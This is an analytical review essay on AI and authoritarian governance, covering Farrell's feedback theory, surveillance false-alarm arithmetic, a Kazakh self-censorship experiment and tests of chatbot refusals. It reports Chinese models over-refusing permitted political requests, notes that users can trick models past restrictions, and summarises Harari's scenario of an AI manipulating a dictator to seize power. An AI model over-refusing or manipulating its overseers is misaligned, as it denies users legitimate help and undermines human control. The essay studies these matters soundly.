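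## 2023 to 2026: Farrell's wider theory, language models and newer evidence

While other researchers tested the conjecture, Farrell developed it into a general theory of how algorithms affect the societies that use them. Farrell and Fourcade (2023) named the theory in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*. High-tech modernism is the use of machine learning to organise social, economic and political life. It differs from Scott's high modernism mainly in how well people can see the categories others put them in.

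People who can see a category can respond to it, as French peasants did when they built houses with fewer windows. American lenders once refused loans to whole neighbourhoods, most of them Black, and anyone who looked at a map could find the pattern and campaign against it. After the law forbade this, lenders turned to individual scores, which can now draw on signals as weak as the average battery level of an applicant's phone. An applicant refused a loan because of that signal will probably never know the reason, and has no neighbours with the same grievance.

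Farrell and Fourcade argue that under the old bureaucracies the public usually noticed failures and officials ignored them. Authoritarian governments tolerated little beyond passive resistance, but this was feedback of a sort, because officials could eventually tell that something was wrong with a quota if villagers were deliberately slow to meet it. People who don't know how a program has classified them can't resist even passively. This strengthens the 2019 argument about dictatorships, but it also narrows the difference between dictatorships and democracies, on which that argument depends, because voters can't organise against a score they have never seen.

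In *High-Tech Modernism*, a reply in the same journal, the economist and investor William Janeway (2023) observed that the theory seems to assume the capitalist West, and that a Chinese or Russian version would probably need a different analysis. He did not supply one, but the point is fair. Farrell and Fourcade take many of their examples from companies such as Netflix and Amazon, which lose money if they misjudge their customers too badly. A police force has no such reason to avoid mistakes. Classification in Xinjiang was not invisible either, since people knew when a checkpoint alarm had gone off, even if nobody told them why.

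Janeway also pointed out that accidental correlations multiply as data grow, which is a problem for Harari's view that more data make better algorithms. Suppose a police file holds 1,000 facts about each person. Even if no two facts were related, about 25,000 of the 499,500 possible pairs would pass the usual 5 percent test for statistical significance. Adding more facts about each person makes accidental correlations more numerous, although adding more people makes them weaker.

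### From Silicon Valley to Washington

When Scott died in 2024, Farrell wrote a tribute, *High Modernism made our world*, which compares the ambitions of Silicon Valley with those of Soviet planners. He did not repeat the claim about autocrats there, but he asked whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would worsen or ease the problems Scott described, and he left the question open. A language model learns statistical patterns from enormous quantities of text, and it may pick up some of the practical knowledge missing from the explicit rules that Scott's planners used. That would weaken Scott's main explanation of why plans fail. But a model can learn only what somebody has written down, which excludes much of what Scott's farmers knew.

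Farrell (2025) returns to autocrats in *AI as Governance*, a review article for political scientists. It compares AI with markets, bureaucracies and democracy, all of which reduce complicated social information to something people can act on and lose part of it in the process. Farrell thinks AI may help authoritarian governments sift vast quantities of data while reinforcing their political biases and making them less able to see what matters for their survival. His language is much milder than in 2019, when he expected something radically monstrous and unstable. He also says there is far too little research on the subject. Governments in China, India and Europe had shown much interest in AI but were slow to deploy it, which may partly explain the lack of research.

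By 2026 Farrell was writing about the United States. In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* he introduced "AI as Social Technology", a paper he had written with the statistician Cosma Shalizi. DOGE was Elon Musk's project to cut back the American federal bureaucracy under Donald Trump. Farrell and Shalizi argue that it was partly inspired by the belief that AI would soon match human ability in every area, so that a president could replace obstructive officials with software that followed orders. Farrell notes that, by this reasoning, the leaders of the Chinese Communist Party could do the same. He contrasts DOGE with reformers who want better feedback between the top and bottom of government and more freedom for officials to respond to the public.

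Farrell's argument about correction also applies to America, though he does not predict the same outcome there as he did for China. An official who delays an order may be sabotaging it or may know that it will not work. A leader who replaces that official with a program that carries out every order prevents the sabotage but also loses the warning.

Farrell and Shalizi imagine senior officials in China asking language models to assess their subordinates. The subordinates could then have their staff write documents designed to produce favorable assessments, much as commune officials once inflated their harvest figures. Farrell and Shalizi decline to say which side would win.

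### The calibration dilemma

This problem is central to a broader argument by Anastasopoulos and Lian, who distinguish between identifying known suspects and finding unknown opponents. A program that looks for opponents typically gives each person a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which the police act. Setting it low means harassing many innocent people, who come to resent the government, while setting it high means missing real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. They expect governments to alternate between the two errors, tightening control at sensitive moments and then abruptly loosening it.

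Their main case is the health code, an app that China used during the Covid-19 pandemic. It showed each person as green, yellow or red, and the colour could determine whether they could travel, enter a public place or leave home. People whom the system wrongly marked red had no workable way to appeal. In 2022, when a scandal at rural banks in Henan left depositors trying to recover their money, local officials reportedly turned the depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to protest.

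That October, banners attacking the "dictator" appeared on a bridge in Beijing. In November, crowds in several cities protested against the zero-Covid policy, under which the government had imposed lockdowns for nearly three years. Many held up blank sheets of paper, which expressed dissent without any forbidden words. On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of Covid restrictions since the pandemic began. It later detained or pressured some protesters.

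The case fits the theory only loosely. Officials in Henan were using the red codes to stop a protest, so those codes were not prediction errors. The lockdowns probably angered more people than mistaken codes did, and a government could have enforced lockdowns with paper passes. Economic strain also pushed Beijing to change course.

It is better evidence for Farrell's point about feedback. The codes could help officials find people who might be infected, but they did not measure how much longer everyone else would tolerate the rules. The government learned this from street protests and acted on it within weeks, far faster than in the great famine. A state with very few formal ways to correct its errors can still learn from a protest it has failed to prevent.

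### Would better AI solve it?

Anastasopoulos and Lian say that it would not, because real threats are so rare that false alarms will always outnumber them. They write that "No amount of processing power can change this arithmetic", but the arithmetic depends on the error rate, which engineers can lower. Suppose a population of a million includes ten real threats, and the program catches all ten in every case:

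| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Number flagged by mistake | Real threats among all those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 10 | 50% |

In the last row, the police have a list of twenty people, half of whom are real threats, and a small police station could investigate them all. The same error rate across a country of 1.4 billion would produce about 14,000 false alarms. A government willing to detain hundreds of thousands of people in Xinjiang could easily tolerate that many.

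The police could also add a second check instead of relying on a single near-perfect program. A second check that also wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent people would cut 10,000 false alarms to about 100, if it made its mistakes about different people. But two programs trained on the same arrest records would tend to wrongly flag the same people.

Anastasopoulos and Lian make a stronger case for two other obstacles, which faster computers would not remove. The first is that people adapt by inventing new slang or leaving their phones at home, so a program trained on last year's behaviour looks for the wrong signs. The police can adapt too, and in Xinjiang they treated avoiding one's own front door as suspicious. The second is that officials distort the data. Local governments have a reason to suppress alerts if Beijing demands stability, and to inflate them if it demands vigilance. Companies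 that sell surveillance systems may also exaggerate their accuracy.

These obstacles also make it hard for a government to know which row of the table applies to it. To measure false alarms, it needs an independent record of who was really a threat, but it mostly has a record of whom it arrested. If the police obtain confessions from most of the people a program flags, the program will appear excellent. So a government could pay for the accuracy in the bottom row, get the accuracy in the top one, and never find out. This is close to what Farrell feared in 2019. Unlike the claim about rare threats, it would hold even if the technology changed.

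### Reminding people that they are watched

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that surveillance can also work even when no one is watching, because people who believe the state sees everything will censor themselves. Karpa's *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (2026) tested this in Kazakhstan, an authoritarian country where security forces had killed hundreds of people during protests in January 2022.

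In November 2023 he surveyed 5,025 people online, recruited through social media advertisements. He randomly assigned them to read a reminder that the government might be able to see what they did online, an assurance that encryption protected their answers, or only ordinary instructions. He then asked them whether four things were justified: protesting for political change, helping Russia avoid Western sanctions, Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and working more than 50 hours a week. They could decline to answer. The question about working hours was a check, because a reminder of surveillance should not make anyone nervous about it.

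The reminder raised the share of respondents who declined to answer the three political questions by an average of 3.3 percentage points, and had no effect on the question about work. Most of the effect came from the protest question, where refusals rose by about 4 points from 28.6 percent. The change was only marginally statistically significant for the invasion question and not significant for the sanctions question. The promise of privacy made no measurable difference.

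The reminder raised refusals by 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media, about a third of the sample, and by 0.9 points among everyone else. Karpa suggests that those who followed foreign media have a better sense of which subjects are dangerous. But they were still more willing to answer overall, and he acknowledges that the others may already have been so guarded that a reminder could hardly make them more so.

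So surveillance does cause self-censorship, but the experiment gives only modest support to the idea that it hides public opinion from the ruler. Of those who answered the protest question, 45 percent said protest was justified without the reminder and 44 percent with it, because people on both sides had dropped out. A government reading the poll would have lost some answers but reached almost the same conclusion. Its larger problem is that more than a quarter of respondents would not answer even without a reminder, and promising them privacy did not help. Karpa could count refusals, but he could not tell how many of those who answered were falsifying their preferences.

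### What language models change

In 2019 Farrell could plausibly say that machine learning worked in fewer settings than its reputation suggested. That premise is now considerably weaker, because a ministry that once needed a separate program and thousands of labelled examples for each task can now give a language model its petitions and ask what people are complaining about. Farrell remains sceptical that AI will transform society quickly. In a November interview with Sahay (2026), *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)*, he pointed out that earlier industrial revolutions took decades and described AI as mainly a technology for recombining existing knowledge. But that is most of what a ministry needs to deal with a million unread petitions.

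Farrell's premise that authoritarian governments lack corrective feedback does not depend on AI being weak. If local officials have intercepted the angriest petitioners, a better model will summarize the remaining petitions better, but the summary will still omit the intercepted complaints.

Language models may get around part of the data problem, however. Posts from Twitter improved the censorship program in Yang's experiment, and models trained on text from around the world have already learned from a good deal of such uncensored writing. Chatbots could also become a source of information, because people may tell them things they would never post in public. A government that could read these conversations would have something like an opinion poll that nobody knew they were answering. This would probably work best while people remained unaware of it, and Karpa's results suggest that well-informed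 users would be the first to stop talking.

The state's own rules may also dry up this source. Since 2023 China has required companies that offer AI services to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how such restrictions work in practice. They gave ten models from China, the United States and the open-weight community (whose models anyone can download) requests that differed in only one respect. For example, they asked for the same political help in China, a foreign democracy or an invented country.

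The Chinese models refused substantially more often when the request concerned China. They were also more likely to refuse to help organise people than to help express an opinion, even when the proposed gathering was peaceful and supported the government. This matches earlier research on human censors in China, who removed posts that might bring people together but left up much harsh criticism.

The models did not fully preserve that tolerance. They refused some requests that criticised the government but could not have helped anyone to organise, although a separate test indicated that they could distinguish criticism from content that might help people organise. Liu and colleagues plausibly suggest that this happens because a company gets into trouble for letting forbidden content through but faces little penalty for blocking too much. The state may value criticism as information, but the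 companies have no incentive to preserve it. If this explanation is right, leaders could lose a source of complaints as more political writing passes through chatbots, without anyone having decided to remove it.

Liu and colleagues measured refusals, so they cannot show how much information the government loses. They also caution that the companies differ in their training data and design choices as well as in the laws they face, so the pattern cannot be attributed to regulation alone. Users can also get around some of the restrictions, and the models that refused most often were not the hardest to trick.

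A government might avoid the problem by keeping an unrestricted model for its own officials. This is easy if the restriction is a filter around the model, but harder if training has built it into the weights, the internal numbers that determine the model's answers, because every copy then includes it. Liu and colleagues could not separate the effects of filters and training, but they found the extra caution about China even in models that anyone can download, which suggests that at least some of it is in the weights. An official who asked such a model why a policy was unpopular might get a polite evasion, since the models they tested tended to respond to requests in Chinese by changing the subject instead of refusing outright.

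Foreign models, even those trained in free countries, may be less useful as a substitute for censored criticism than they first appear. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that text from state-controlled media has entered language models' training data, and that exposure to it can make their answers more favourable to the governments concerned. In a study that Slashdot's *New Free Speech Concern* reported in July 2026, Meta's Oversight Board asked ten commercial models, including some from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, for material criticising political leaders. The models were more than twice as likely to refuse when the leader or government was restrictive.

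### Harari on the dangers to dictators

In his book *Nexus* (2024), Harari sees more danger for dictators than he did in his 2018 essay. He still thinks that AI could favour centralised rule, but he gives much more weight to how poorly dictatorships correct their own mistakes. He also points out that a government cannot frighten a chatbot as it frightens a citizen. Russia's constitution promises freedom of speech, for instance, and a chatbot that took the promise at face value might tell users that the government was breaking it. The Chinese models' refusals suggest that developers can suppress many such answers, though not reliably.

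He also warns that a dictator who relies on AI for information could end up controlled by it. He compares this with the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control what information reached him. He argues that an AI trying to take power in a democracy would have to get past courts, legislatures and newspapers, while in a dictatorship it might need to manipulate only one suspicious man.

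Harari and Farrell now agree that a lack of correction weakens dictatorships, though they fear different consequences. Harari's scenario requires an AI that has its own aims, or one that behaves as if it had them. In Farrell's scenario, the program can work as its designers intended and still mislead the ruler, because frightened citizens and ambitious officials wrote the text it summarises.
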